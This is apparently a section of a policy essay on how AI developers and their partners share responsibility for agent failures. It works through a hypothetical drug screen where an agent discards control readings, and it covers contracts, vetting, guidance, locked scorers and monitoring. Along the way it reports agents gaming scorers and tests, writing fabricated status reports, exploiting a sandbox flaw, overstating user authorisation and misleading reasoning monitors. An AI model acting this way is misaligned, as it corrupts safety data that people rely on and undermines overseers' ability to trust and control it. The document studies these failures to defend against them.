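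Mistral, a French developer, takes a different approach with its open-weight model Mistral Medium 3.5. *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety*, by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the model card as giving deployers "primary responsibility" for safety controls specific to their use. This is fair with respect to control, because Mistral can't watch or stop a copy running on someone else's computers.

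But "primary" doesn't mean "sole", and a tendency that Mistral trained into the model isn't specific to anyone's use. Mistral also has a weaker defence than a developer with gated access, because it hasn't checked whether the people who download the model are competent, and many of them may never read the model card.

### Standard commercial terms

Most business customers accept a developer's standard contract. An important part is the indemnity, a promise by one company to cover the other's costs if an outsider sues. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, with the standard business agreement OpenAI published in May 2025.

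| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None for the model or its outputs | The service will broadly match its documentation, but outputs may be wrong |
| Checking outputs | The customer's job, including deciding where human review is appropriate | The customer's job |
| Developer indemnifies customer | For intellectual property claims | For intellectual property claims |
| Customer indemnifies developer | For claims related to the customer's data or its prohibited uses | For claims related to the customer's applications, its content or its breaches of the agreement |
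| Most that either owes the other | 12 months' fees, apart from indemnities | 12 months' fees, apart from indemnities, unpaid fees, gross negligence and wilful misconduct |

OpenAI replaced its agreement on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) confirms that the new version keeps the exceptions listed in the table's last row. If a developer knew that its agents corrupted safety data and told nobody, a partner might invoke the exception for gross negligence and claim more than a year's fees. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, although they apply the cap only as far as the law allows.

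Neither developer offers to cover claims over an injured patient or a hacked server. The partner's promise to cover claims against the developer can be much broader. Suppose the drug company had signed Anthropic's terms and the injured volunteer sued Anthropic. Her claim would arguably relate to data that the company provided, because the agent had discarded the company's control readings. The company might have to pay for Anthropic's defence and any judgment against it. The promise doesn't apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law or breach of the agreement, and lawyers could dispute whether ordinary negligence counts.

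OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, make users of its own agent features responsible for what the agents do and require them to provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. This is sensible advice, but it assigns human review without making it feasible. A reviewer who sees only the final list of cleared compounds cannot notice the missing controls.

Partners that tried GPT-Rosalind early may have had the least protection. The model was a research preview until September, and approved organisations had to accept OpenAI's terms for a "research beta". ConductAtlas' *No liability for Beta Services* (2026) quotes OpenAI's general business terms as excluding all liability for beta services. If that exclusion covered GPT-Rosalind, partners carried the most risk while OpenAI was still learning how the model failed in real laboratories.

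### What a contract can and cannot move

A contract can determine which of the two companies ends up paying. One example is the volunteer's €4 million claim under the EU's revised product law, with the developer 30% at fault. The example assumes that both companies are liable, that the drug company paid the developer €500,000 in fees over the previous year, and that courts apply the contract as written.

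| Arrangement between the companies | Volunteer receives | Developer finally pays | Drug company finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement about costs | €4 million | €1.2 million | €2.8 million |
| Developer's debt to the company capped at a year's fees, and the volunteer sues the company | €4 million | €0.5 million | €3.5 million |
| Drug company indemnifies the developer in full | €4 million | Nothing | €4 million |
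| The same, but the drug company is bankrupt | €4 million | €4 million | Nothing |

The volunteer receives the same amount in every case, because she signed neither the cap nor the indemnity. Anthropic wrote its cap to cover negligence and strict product liability, but the cap limits only what the two signatories owe each other. An indemnity is worth only what the company giving it can pay, as the last row shows, so a developer that relies on one from a small biology start-up should ask about the start-up's insurance.

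A contract usually gives outsiders no rights either. Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement*, which governs membership of its partner programme rather than use of its models, rules out third-party rights. If the drug company's contract had a similar clause, the volunteer couldn't enforce the company's promise to supervise its agent. She could still use the promise as evidence that both companies knew the agent needed supervision.

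Statutory duties are also hard to avoid by contract. A developer can make its partner pay for complying with the EU AI Act, but the regulator can still fine the developer if it doesn't document its model or report a serious incident. The main exception is for suppliers of whole AI systems, who can opt out by forbidding customers to turn those systems into high-risk ones.

Shifting the cost to partners can also make accidents more likely. In the earlier example with 200 partners, the developer would pay for its $20 million fix only if it expected to bear enough of the harm. If every partner indemnified the developer in full and could pay, it would expect to bear none of the harm and might leave the fault in place, even though the fix would be cheap for society.

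### The argument from the partner's acceptance

A developer could defend itself as follows:

1. The developer has checked that the partner is legitimate and competent.
2. The partner understands the risks of the less restricted model and agrees to bear them.
3. The partner is free to refuse.
4. A party that knowingly and freely takes on a risk becomes responsible for the resulting harm, in place of the party that offered it.

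This argument fits some cases well. Suppose a large drug company has its own AI specialists, and the developer warns them plainly that the agent may discard control readings. The specialists leave the readings editable to save a day's work, and the company wastes $400,000 on false hits. It is hard to see why the developer should pay for any of that loss.

Whether the first premise holds depends on what the developer checked. OpenAI's conditions for GPT-Rosalind are mostly about purpose, security and governance. A company can meet all of these and still have nobody who knows how agents cheat. If the developer finds warning signs during vetting and approves the partner anyway, a court may even count the vetting against the developer under the doctrine of negligent entrustment.

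#### Unequal information

The partner can accept only the risks it knows about or could reasonably discover. Anthropic's terms warn customers that factual statements in a model's output may be false or misleading. A careful drug company would therefore check the agent's facts, but it might not think to check whether the agent had deleted half the control samples.

The developer may also know things that no customer could find out. Irregular, for example, probably couldn't have known that Mythos 5 had missed its training on limits. A hosted model can change after the partner signs the contract, so the partner may have accepted the risks of a model it no longer uses.

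Developers can fairly answer that they lack information too. The drug company knows that its control readings are editable, but the developer may not. Researchers have also published a lot about reward hacking, so a partner with AI specialists can't claim that the idea is new to it. The second premise therefore holds for dangers that the developer disclosed or that reasonable tests would have revealed, but not for a specific tendency that the developer knew about and kept to itself.

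#### Unequal bargaining power

A small partner has little say over the terms. Anthropic can change its commercial terms with 30 days' notice, and it can change the partner-network agreement immediately by posting a new version. If a partner objects to the new version, its only remedy is to leave, which may be a poor option for a start-up that has spent a year building its research around one model.

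Large buyers get better terms. The Glasswing partners got the confidentiality they asked for, and a version of OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers includes a partial refund if OpenAI discontinues a service. The start-up also has some choice, since it could use the ordinary GPT-5.5. That model did only somewhat worse on OpenAI's test of practical laboratory work but would refuse more of the start-up's questions.

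Unequal bargaining power is a good reason to read one-sided clauses narrowly, but it doesn't cancel the partner's consent. A company that knew exactly what could go wrong and signed anyway still chose to accept the terms, even if it disliked them.

#### Absent third parties

The argument is weakest when someone outside the contract gets hurt. The volunteer signed a consent form about the risks of a new drug, but nobody asked her about an agent that might corrupt the safety data. A drug company can accept a risk to its own budget, but it has no authority to accept a risk to a volunteer's liver on her behalf. The online shop and its 400 customers hadn't agreed to anything.

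The fourth premise also depends on responsibility being a fixed amount, so that whatever the partner accepts reduces the developer's share. Damages set by a court are divided that way, but moral responsibility isn't. If two people carry a ladder carelessly and hit a passer-by, a private agreement that the one in front will take the blame doesn't change the fact that the one behind was careless too. Similarly, accepting responsibility adds to a partner's duties to outsiders but doesn't remove the developer's.

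### What vetting does for an honest partner

Vetting is well suited to preventing deliberate misuse because the developer checks who the applicant is and what it wants. Suppose 1,000 organisations apply for access to a biology model, and 10 of them intend to misuse it. If the developer approves only one of those 10, along with 900 of the 990 honest applicants, vetting reduces the number of would-be misusers with access by 90%.

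Suppose that each honest partner has a 2% chance per year of an agent corrupting its safety data. The 990 would have about 20 such failures a year without vetting, and the 900 would have 18 with it. The number drops only because vetting turns honest applicants away, and the risk at each approved partner is still 2%.

A developer can't learn how an agent will respond to a badly designed scorer by checking that a company's scientists are honest. Rules about permitted use have the same limit. A security firm can sincerely promise to attack only authorised systems, but its agent may still look for the answer outside them. OpenAI's checks for signs of misuse by GPT-Rosalind's customers don't help much either, because an agent that discards controls during an approved drug screen shows none of those signs.

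A developer could vet the workflow as well as the customer. If OpenAI made partners keep control readings out of the agent's reach, and half of the 900 did so successfully, the 18 failures would fall to about nine. Vetting workflows would take more work than checking a company's registration, and some partners wouldn't want to reveal how their research works, but the developer would only need to ask about the few settings that matter most.

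Relaxing the safeguards makes the developer more responsible if those safeguards would have prevented the failure. In the drug screen, they probably wouldn't have. A model that refused dangerous questions about pathogens could still throw out control samples, and a filter for weapons work wouldn't flag it. The developer's responsibility there depends mainly on what it knew about the model's tendency to tamper and whether it told the company.

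Anthropic's tests of its public filters suggest that, in cybersecurity, the same safeguards can stop both a criminal and an honest firm's agent that strays from its target. A developer that switches these filters off for a trusted firm removes a protection for outsiders that the firm's good character doesn't replace. The developer should therefore provide another safeguard, such as a network that physically can't reach any system outside the agreed target. If the developer fails to do so and the agent breaks into an outsider's server, the decision to relax the filters is one of the causes of the harm, whatever the firm has signed.

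## Guidance a developer can reasonably give

A short warning about control readings might stop an agent from corrupting a drug company's screen, whereas vetting the company does nothing to prevent this. Warnings also take little effort, because a developer that has studied a failure once can tell every partner about it. Developers already publish plenty of advice, though, and much of it wouldn't have helped the drug company.

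### When guidance is adequate

Guidance is adequate if it meets three conditions:

1. It states a known failure specifically enough for a partner to act on it.
2. It reaches the person who builds the workflow.
3. That person can follow it.

A disclaimer that outputs may be wrong and that customers should check them fails the first condition. It is true of every model and every task, so the drug company learns nothing from it about control readings. A useful notice might read:

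> In our tests, an agent discarded control readings in 30 of 100 screens when its score depended on hits and on agreement between controls, and in 4 of 100 when its score didn't depend on the controls. We recommend keeping the readings where the agent can't change them.

The second condition fails if the notice goes only to the purchasing department. It can also fail when a partner gets the model through a cloud service. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that such a partner may have no contract with the developer. The notice then arrives only if the cloud company passes it on.

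Advice to read the agent's full reasoning would fail the third condition if the developer provides only a summary, as Anthropic does for Claude Fable 5, according to its *Prompting Claude Fable 5*. Advice to have an expert check every decision would also fail it if the agent makes 10,000 decisions in an afternoon.

### Six precautions in the drug screen

The original screen produced 99 false hits with all the controls and 495 after tampering. If the 30% in the notice is accurate, the company should expect an average of about 218.

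Guidance should include measured rates of reward hacking so that partners can decide which precautions to buy. The extra 119 false hits cost about $119,000 in follow-up experiments, so a precaution that costs $20,000 and mostly works is worth buying. Guidance should also describe the conditions that raise the rate. Hamin and Edelman mention an experiment in which researchers built impossible versions of common tests, and some leading models cheated in most cases. A partner that knows this has good reason to check that its task can be done.

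A rate from one setting may be of little use in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, in the company's internal use, Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). If a screen took 2,000 completions and the rate were exactly 0.01%, the chance of at least one workaround would be about 18%. The figure also doesn't measure how often an agent discards controls, which breaks no permission if the agent is allowed to edit them.

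The second precaution is to state what is in and out of scope. The drug company could tell the agent that it may read every measurement and propose hits, but may not exclude a control. If this halved the tampering rate to 15%, the expected number of false hits would fall from 218 to about 158. Anthropic recommends explicit limits for Fable 5 because the model occasionally does things nobody requested, such as drafting an email. Anthropic also states that Fable 5 isn't intended for biology or offensive cybersecurity, which is useful for partners to know before building anything.

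An agent also needs an allowed way to report that it can't do the task. Suppose the 10,000 compounds are spread evenly over 100 plates, and the controls on 10 plates really do disagree. An agent with no other option may discard controls until those plates pass. If it can report the plates as unusable, it analyses 9,000 compounds and the company repeats the other 1,000. The expected number of hits then drops from 189 to about 170, so a scorer that counts total hits still penalises the honest report. Counting hits per usable plate would remove the penalty.

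Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a suitable instruction for programming work: Claude should report an infeasible task or an incorrect test "rather than working around them". *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model that made 847 consecutive attempts, with increasingly exotic workarounds, when a broken tool returned no output.

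The fourth precaution is a scorer that the agent can't alter. If a separate program calculates the threshold from all the original controls, the threshold stays at 2.33 standard deviations and the expected number of false hits stays at 99, whatever the agent does to its own copy. The protection has to cover the scorer's inputs as well as its code, because the drug company's agent left the quality check alone and changed the readings that went into it.

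The company can also test the agent's work on samples the agent hasn't seen. It could add 200 known inactive compounds and label them like all the others. The workflow should flag about two of them if the agent kept every control, but about ten after tampering. If the company rejects any screen that flags six or more, it will catch about 94% of the tampered screens and reject fewer than 2% of the untampered ones.

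OpenAI's *Graders* recommends that companies fine-tuning models make a similar comparison. A model that has learned to exploit an automatic grader will score well with that grader but badly with human experts. OpenAI is phasing out these grading tools, but the comparison doesn't depend on them.

The samples have to be new to the model. Endor Labs, a security company, tested Fable 5 on 200 coding tasks, using prompts hardened against cheating, and still confirmed cheating on 38. In nearly all of these cases, the model had memorised the fix in training, and Endor Labs says no instruction can prevent that. A model might likewise remember published results for well-known compounds, so unpublished results make a better test. The model should also be unable to look up the answers. Hamin and Edelman report that when the testing company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, where many test answers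 were available, models' performance fell by about 15%.

The last precaution is human approval before any step that is costly or impossible to reverse. If a person has to approve the follow-up experiments and begins with 50 random hits, a corrupted screen puts $50,000 at risk instead of $585,000. In the screen for toxic compounds, the step that needs approval is giving the drug to a volunteer.

Anthropic suggests instructing Claude to ask before deleting files or posting to outside services. It acknowledges that the recommended wording "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything", so for payments it tells customers to have a person approve each use of a tool that can move money, or to give the agent a tool for requesting payments and none for sending them. The drug company could handle laboratory orders in the same way.

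### An experiment on locking the scorer

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured what a locked scorer prevents and what drawbacks it has. Their agents had to improve machine-learning programs that judged credit risk, classified images, or decided whether a sentence was positive or negative. Each agent worked in a fresh folder with the training program, the data and the script that calculated the final score. It could edit any of these files, and the ordinary agents' instructions asked only for a better score.

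Atinafu and Cohen looked for two kinds of cheating. An agent could tamper with the scoring script, or its training program could read the test data, which is called leakage. They compared four levels of protection, first with scripted attacks that tried both kinds of cheating every time, and then with ordinary agents.

| Protection | What the scripted attacks achieved | Ordinary agents' runs with a corrupted score |
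|---|---|---|
| None | Tampering and leakage | 50% |
| Locked scorer | Leakage only | 0% |
| No access to test data during training | Tampering only | 50% |
| Both protections | Neither | 0% |

The lock prevents the agent's edits from affecting the score without changing the agent's behaviour. The agent can still rewrite the script in its folder, but the score comes from an untouched copy elsewhere.

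Locking the scorer increased the ordinary agents' median running time by 25% to 31%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute this to extra checks and repeated evaluations. In control runs, where the agent changed nothing, both protections together added only about 2%. If the drug company's analysis took eight hours, a similar delay would add two to two and a half hours, which is worth accepting to avoid 396 false hits.

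The 50% figure doesn't show how often a current model would tamper, because the experiment used two small, old open-weight models. It also combines two versions of the ordinary agent, run equally often, so it would be exactly 50% if one version always tampered and the other never did. The evidence about the lock is stronger, because the lock held against attacks designed to defeat the scorer. But it wouldn't stop an agent from corrupting the data that a scorer legitimately reads, as happened in the drug screen.

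### Whether instructions work on their own

Telling an agent not to cheat takes almost no effort, but the results vary from model to model. *Reward Hacking* gives the cheating rates of two Anthropic models with and without such an instruction.

| Task | Model | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible coding tasks | Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
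| Operating a computer | Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Operating a computer | Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The increase in the last row may be due to chance, but it is a good reason not to assume that an instruction that helps with one model will help with another. Anthropic likewise tells customers to retest any technique that it measured on a different model. Some cheating remained even in the table's best result, as it did with the prompt in *BAITBENCH*.

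Instructions seem to work better against false reports. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5 to check each claim of progress against the results "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports", even on tasks designed to provoke them. Anthropic gives no rates, and it was testing its own product. The instruction might not help the drug company much, since an agent that had discarded half the controls could truthfully report that the quality check had passed.

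Instructions are therefore worth giving, but a developer shouldn't present them as a substitute for a locked scorer. A partner that can do only one should usually lock the scorer.

### What the labs' documentation leaves out

Anthropic's published advice on reward hacking is fairly good for programmers. *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude can focus too heavily on passing tests, and it provides an instruction that programmers can copy. The advice meets all three conditions for a programmer who reads the page.

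It would probably fail the drug company on the first two. The passage concerns code and gives no rates, and nothing in it suggests that an agent might discard laboratory data. It is also far down a page that covers 16 models and includes advice on slide presentations and website design, so a toxicologist setting up a screen might never find it. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 also covers Mythos 5, which vetted partners can use with fewer safeguards, but the guide has no advice on setting up laboratory or security work.

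Some sensible advice can also make reward hacking easier. For programming, Anthropic recommends giving Claude a check it can run, such as a set of tests, and letting it continue until the check passes. Without a check, an agent may stop as soon as the work looks finished. But if the partner uses the same check to decide whether to accept the work, the agent can see exactly what it has to satisfy. The partner should therefore keep a second check that the agent can't see.

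A sample prompt for long tasks tells Claude to be "as persistent and autonomous as possible". It is meant to stop Claude from quitting early when its context window is nearly full. But a partner that copied the prompt without also permitting Claude to report that a task is impossible could encourage the kind of persistence that contributed to the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives advice on graders to companies that train a model further. It says tasks should be "guess-proof", for instance by replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones, so that training doesn't reward lucky guesses. This advice is valuable to those companies, but the drug company used its model as supplied, so it needed to know what the model had already learned.

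### Extra precautions for biology and security

A biology partner should save the original control readings before the agent starts and keep them where the agent can't change them. The partner then has an accurate threshold for the current screen and evidence if something goes wrong later. The developer doesn't need to know any biology to recommend this, only that its agents sometimes remove inconvenient data.

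Independent laboratory confirmation protects against unforeseen failures. Suppose the tampered safety screen wrongly clears 25 toxic compounds, and a second laboratory tests every cleared compound with a method that catches 90% of toxic ones. On average, two or three would get through. The second laboratory should use its own controls and a different method, because repeating the first analysis on the same altered data would repeat its mistakes.

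For security work, the developer should tell partners to get written authorisation from the owner of every target. The authorisation should list exact addresses, since a company name can match the wrong business. The partner's network should block all other addresses. A statement in the prompt that the agent has permission isn't enough. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. In rare cases during internal use, Mythos 5.1 also overstated what a user had authorised.

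The partner should then check the isolation before every run by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine. In the online shop example, this would have revealed the wrong network permissions before the agent copied 400 people's records. A single barrier may still fail. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment around it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but an agent's ability to get out of one sandbox is a good reason to put the machine on a network with no route to the internet.

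Security partners also need stop conditions. Software should end the run if the agent contacts an unlisted address, the target disappears or time runs out. Written reminders are a poor substitute, because those given to Mythos 5 lost much of their effect within a few turns. The time limit matters because, according to Irregular, the intrusions in its exercises came late in long runs.

### What the developer doesn't know

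A developer that doesn't understand its partners' work owes them less detailed guidance, but it still owes them some because, as Schnurr points out, a supplier may know about updates and emerging risks that its customers have never heard of. The developer can report that its agents sometimes remove data that lowers their score, and leave the partner to work out which data that might be. If the developer has approved the partner for drug screening, it can also ask which files the agent can edit. A partner that refuses to answer has less reason to complain that the guidance was too general.

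Schnurr calls information that a supplier sends without being asked "push" and information that the customer requests "pull". Push works better for a newly discovered failure, which the drug company wouldn't know to ask about, while pull suits questions about the company's own workflow. Schnurr also wants customers to send information back to the supplier, so that it can warn the others when one of them has an accident.

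His paper is a legal and policy analysis with no data on whether these methods work. CERRE's members include Microsoft and Apple, and several members supported or commented on the series. The paper covers systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. The drug screen isn't one of them, but a developer could use the same methods in any partnership.

### Unread, vague or too sensitive to share

Even a good notice helps only the partners that act on it. If 60% of 200 partners read it and half of those change their workflow, the other 140 are no safer. A developer can reach more of them by building the precaution into its product, for example by supplying agent software that keeps the scorer locked unless the customer deliberately unlocks it.

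Developers' public disclosures also leave a lot out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may come from new criteria and newly added companies, but scores also fell for OpenAI (by 14 points) and Anthropic (by 5), which were scored in both years. Companies often publish test results without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, so a partner may be unable to tell whether the results apply to its own workflow. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests, so it is harder to rule out that the models had memorised answers.

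The index covers only public information, so a partner with gated access may learn more in private. Business customers may also be able to get better information, since companies that sell mainly to other businesses were consistently more open, and IBM scored 95. Wan and colleagues think the differences mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency. If so, the large developers could tell their partners more than they do.

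Some information needs protection. A detailed account of how to bypass a model's safety filters would help criminals, and a full explanation of why an agent cheats might reveal how the developer trained it. Schnurr proposes matching the method of disclosure to the sensitivity of the information. A supplier could publish general facts, share test results with customers under a confidentiality agreement, and show its most sensitive findings only to a regulator or a trusted outside body that can check them. He also warns that suppliers may withdraw from sensitive fields if the duty to share is unclear or excessive.

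However, secrecy is a weak excuse for withholding this guidance in the drug screen. The company needed to know that the agent might discard control readings, how often this had happened and how to prevent it. That information wouldn't help anyone make a weapon, and it would tell competitors little about the developer's training methods. In security work, the developer can likewise disclose that its agents sometimes leave the target network. It doesn't have to publish the commands they used.

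## Monitoring and the duty to act on what it shows

Guidance covers only the failures a developer already knows about. The developer learns about new ones by monitoring how partners use its model or from partners who report them, and it may then have to act on what it learns.

### What a developer can and can't observe

If the developer hosts the model, every prompt and output passes through its servers. For an agent, this includes the commands the model writes and any results the partner's software sends back. In the drug screen, the developer could catch the agent writing a command to delete the 12 highest control readings on a plate, if someone had set up a check for it.

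Developers run classifiers, automated filters that flag suspicious text, and also monitor each account's overall activity. A burst of requests at 3 a.m. from a new country may mean someone has stolen a customer's password. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI combines such signals with information from customers and, where available, review by specialists.

The developer never sees much of a partner's work. If the agent runs a script on the drug company's own computers and the script returns only "quality check passed", the developer doesn't receive the readings. It also won't learn the results of laboratory retests, or that a volunteer has fallen ill, unless someone tells it. If a partner runs a copy of an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer receives no data from it.

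Some customers have zero data retention, meaning the developer doesn't store their prompts and outputs. The developer can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't go back and compare requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives an example of an attack that such checks miss, in which the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work.

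Partners that buy access through a cloud company can also be harder to observe. Google Cloud turns off prompt logging by default for other developers' models, except the most capable ones. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS blocks requests to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless the customer agrees to share data with Anthropic, which says that retained data stays in AWS. These terms are consistent if Anthropic's checks run inside AWS, but a partner with confidential data should ask whether they do.

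### What the main developers keep

Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models, which include Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Eligible businesses can temporarily use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications, though Anthropic can withdraw it after misuse. This option isn't available for the Mythos models, which partners use with fewer safeguards.

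OpenAI grants zero data retention to approved customers, who are then responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI can withdraw this for a particular customer and model if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Approval for its cybersecurity programme doesn't include zero data retention by default, so OpenAI normally keeps some data from its riskiest security customers.

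Google's terms vary more. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* applies its stricter logging rules to only one Google model, a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser cybersecurity limits.

| Models | What the company keeps by default | Who can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable and Mythos | All prompts and outputs, for at least 30 days | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers |
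| OpenAI's models through its developer interface | Monitoring logs, for up to 30 days, or longer if needed to protect a third party | Depends on the customer's arrangement |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment | Google staff, but not for customers with a negotiated master agreement |
| Other Gemini models | Suspicious prompts only, for up to 90 days | The same |

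Keeping chats for thirty days allows enough time to investigate a break-in that somebody notices quickly. That period is short for biology, where a volunteer's liver damage may appear six months after the screen. According to an older Anthropic page on personal data, the company keeps flagged chats for up to two years, but that helps only if a filter flagged the chat.

### Why misuse filters miss reward hacking

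A misuse filter flags things a criminal would want, so it flags nothing the drug company's agent does. The agent plots the controls, removes a few that look odd and runs the quality check, as an honest analyst might.

A monitor that compared plates would do better. Suppose 60 of the 100 plates fail the quality check at first, and the agent removes controls from all 60 but from none of the other 40. That looks like an attempt to pass the check, but a conscientious analyst would also look harder at plates that failed. The laboratory's notebook can help distinguish the two, because it records whether there was an independent reason to remove a reading, such as a pipetting error.

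Developers have started to monitor for misbehaving agents as well as malicious customers. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it is deploying such monitoring broadly. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, it found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This approach should work fairly well for an agent that rewrites its own tests, because that looks much the same in any company's code. It may work less well for laboratory data, which differ from one partner to the next.

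An agent's explanation can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran the records of its own incidents through new monitors that read a model's reasoning. These monitors would have missed Mythos 5's malicious package, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated convinced them too. Monitors that could block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably.

Anthropic now asks its outside testers to give their monitors the scope of each exercise. A monitor can then compare the agent's actions with what the agent is allowed to do, and rely less on what the agent says. In a customer's deployment, only the customer can supply that scope.

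### The base-rate problem

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare. Suppose a developer handles 1,000,000 sessions in a month, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector catches 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 harmful sessions and 9,999 harmless ones.

- Harmful sessions flagged: 95% of 100, or 95.
- Harmless sessions flagged: 1% of 999,900, or 9,999.
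- Share of alarms that are real: 95 out of 10,094, or 0.94%.

If each alarm takes an hour to investigate, the developer needs about 63 full-time reviewers, and 99 of every 100 alarms they investigate will be false. People who see mostly false alarms get used to dismissing alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives.

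A second stage of review makes the work manageable. Suppose a slower, more thorough AI model reads every flagged session in full, at $1 each, and confirms 85 of the 95 harmful sessions but also wrongly confirms 200 harmless ones. People then investigate 285 sessions instead of 10,094, and about 30% of them are harmful.

| | People review every alarm | AI review first, then people |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that people investigate | 10,094 | 285 |
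| Cost at $100 an hour | $1,009,400 | $38,594, including the AI review |
| Harmful sessions found, if people never err | 95 | 85 |

The second stage saves about $971,000 and misses ten more harmful sessions, or about $97,000 saved for each additional session missed. That is worthwhile if a typical harmful session wastes an hour of someone's time. If a session might lead to an outbreak, the developer should pay for human reviewers, or at least send every alarm about pathogens straight to them.

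These numbers also depend on the second model making different mistakes from the detector. If both miss a harmful session for the same reason, perhaps because it contains a persuasive but false explanation, adding a stage won't help much.

Anthropic did something similar when it searched 481 million transcripts for incidents like those at Irregular. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again. They involved seven runs, or about one for every 1.3 million flagged transcripts. Most of the flags weren't errors, since many legitimate runs use the internet, but Claude still had to check them.

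The problem is much less severe for a failure that is common among a known group of partners. The same detector gives very different results as the harmful share rises:

| Harmful sessions per million | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 300,000 | 285,000 | 7,000 | 98% |

The last row matches the hypothetical notice in which agents discarded controls in 30 of 100 screens. A developer that knows which partners run screens with editable controls could look for tampering there and trust most of what it found. Developers have built most of their monitoring for a harder case, rare misuse among millions of ordinary customers.

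### From knowledge to duty

The case for a duty to act goes like this:

1. A developer that monitors its model will sometimes learn of a danger that the people at risk know nothing about.
2. It helped to create the danger by supplying the model.
3. It can often reduce the danger at modest cost, for instance by sending a message or stopping a run.
4. A party that knows of a serious danger, helped to create it and can cheaply reduce it ought to do so.

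This is persuasive when the developer knows about the danger. If its staff have read the log in which an agent copies 400 people's records from an online shop, they can't decently ignore it. But a raw alarm that is right less than 1% of the time doesn't give the developer that knowledge, only a duty to investigate. The duty to act on the danger grows as the evidence improves.

#### It rewards not looking

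If knowledge creates duties, a developer can avoid them by storing nothing. AI companies must report apparent child sexual abuse images, for example, but American law doesn't require them to search for such images, so a company that never looked would have much less to report. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges the reporting duty and says that OpenAI keeps flagged images for review even under zero data retention.

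Judging developers by what reasonable checks would have found reduces this incentive, but competition affects what seems reasonable. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic expected its 30-day rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI announced an alternative that preserved zero data retention, and Anthropic softened its own rule soon afterwards. A developer that monitors voluntarily can lose customers to one that doesn't, which is a good argument for requiring every developer that supplies models with reduced safeguards to do some monitoring.

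#### It intrudes on confidential research

A drug company's prompts may contain unpublished compounds and patients' medical details. The company may not want an AI developer to read them, especially one that might someday sell drug discovery services. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions drug-safety reports among the documents that many customers can show only to certain staff.

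Developers are trying to solve this with automated review. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, software compares a customer's interactions over time, and OpenAI staff receive only the category and severity of an alert, not the text. The customer sees the full alert and can choose to share more, for instance to appeal a decision.

Monitoring that shows the developer only an alert's category and severity protects privacy, but it limits how the developer can respond. If the developer knows only that an alert was "cyber, high severity", it can suspend the customer, but it can't warn an online shop that somebody has the shop's customer records, because it doesn't know that a shop was involved.

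#### It makes partners careless

A partner may stop checking its own workflow if it thinks the developer is monitoring it. Suppose there would be 100 failures a year without any checks, and the partner's own checks catch 80, leaving 20. If the developer's monitoring then catches half of those, 10 remain. But if the partner drops its checks, the monitoring catches half of the original 100 and 50 remain, which is 30 more than before the monitoring began.

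A developer can reduce this risk by telling partners plainly what it doesn't look for. It could tell a drug company, "We monitor for weapons work and stolen passwords. We do not check whether your agent has tampered with your data." The company would then have little doubt that checking the data is its own job. None of the three objections defeats the argument, but together they show that a duty to monitor everything would be a mistake.

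### Who should do the monitoring?

**The developer** can compare many partners and is the only party that can change the model. If agents at six companies start deleting controls after an update, each company may think the problem is local, while the developer could see that several companies have it. The developer's main disadvantage is that it knows little about the partner's work.

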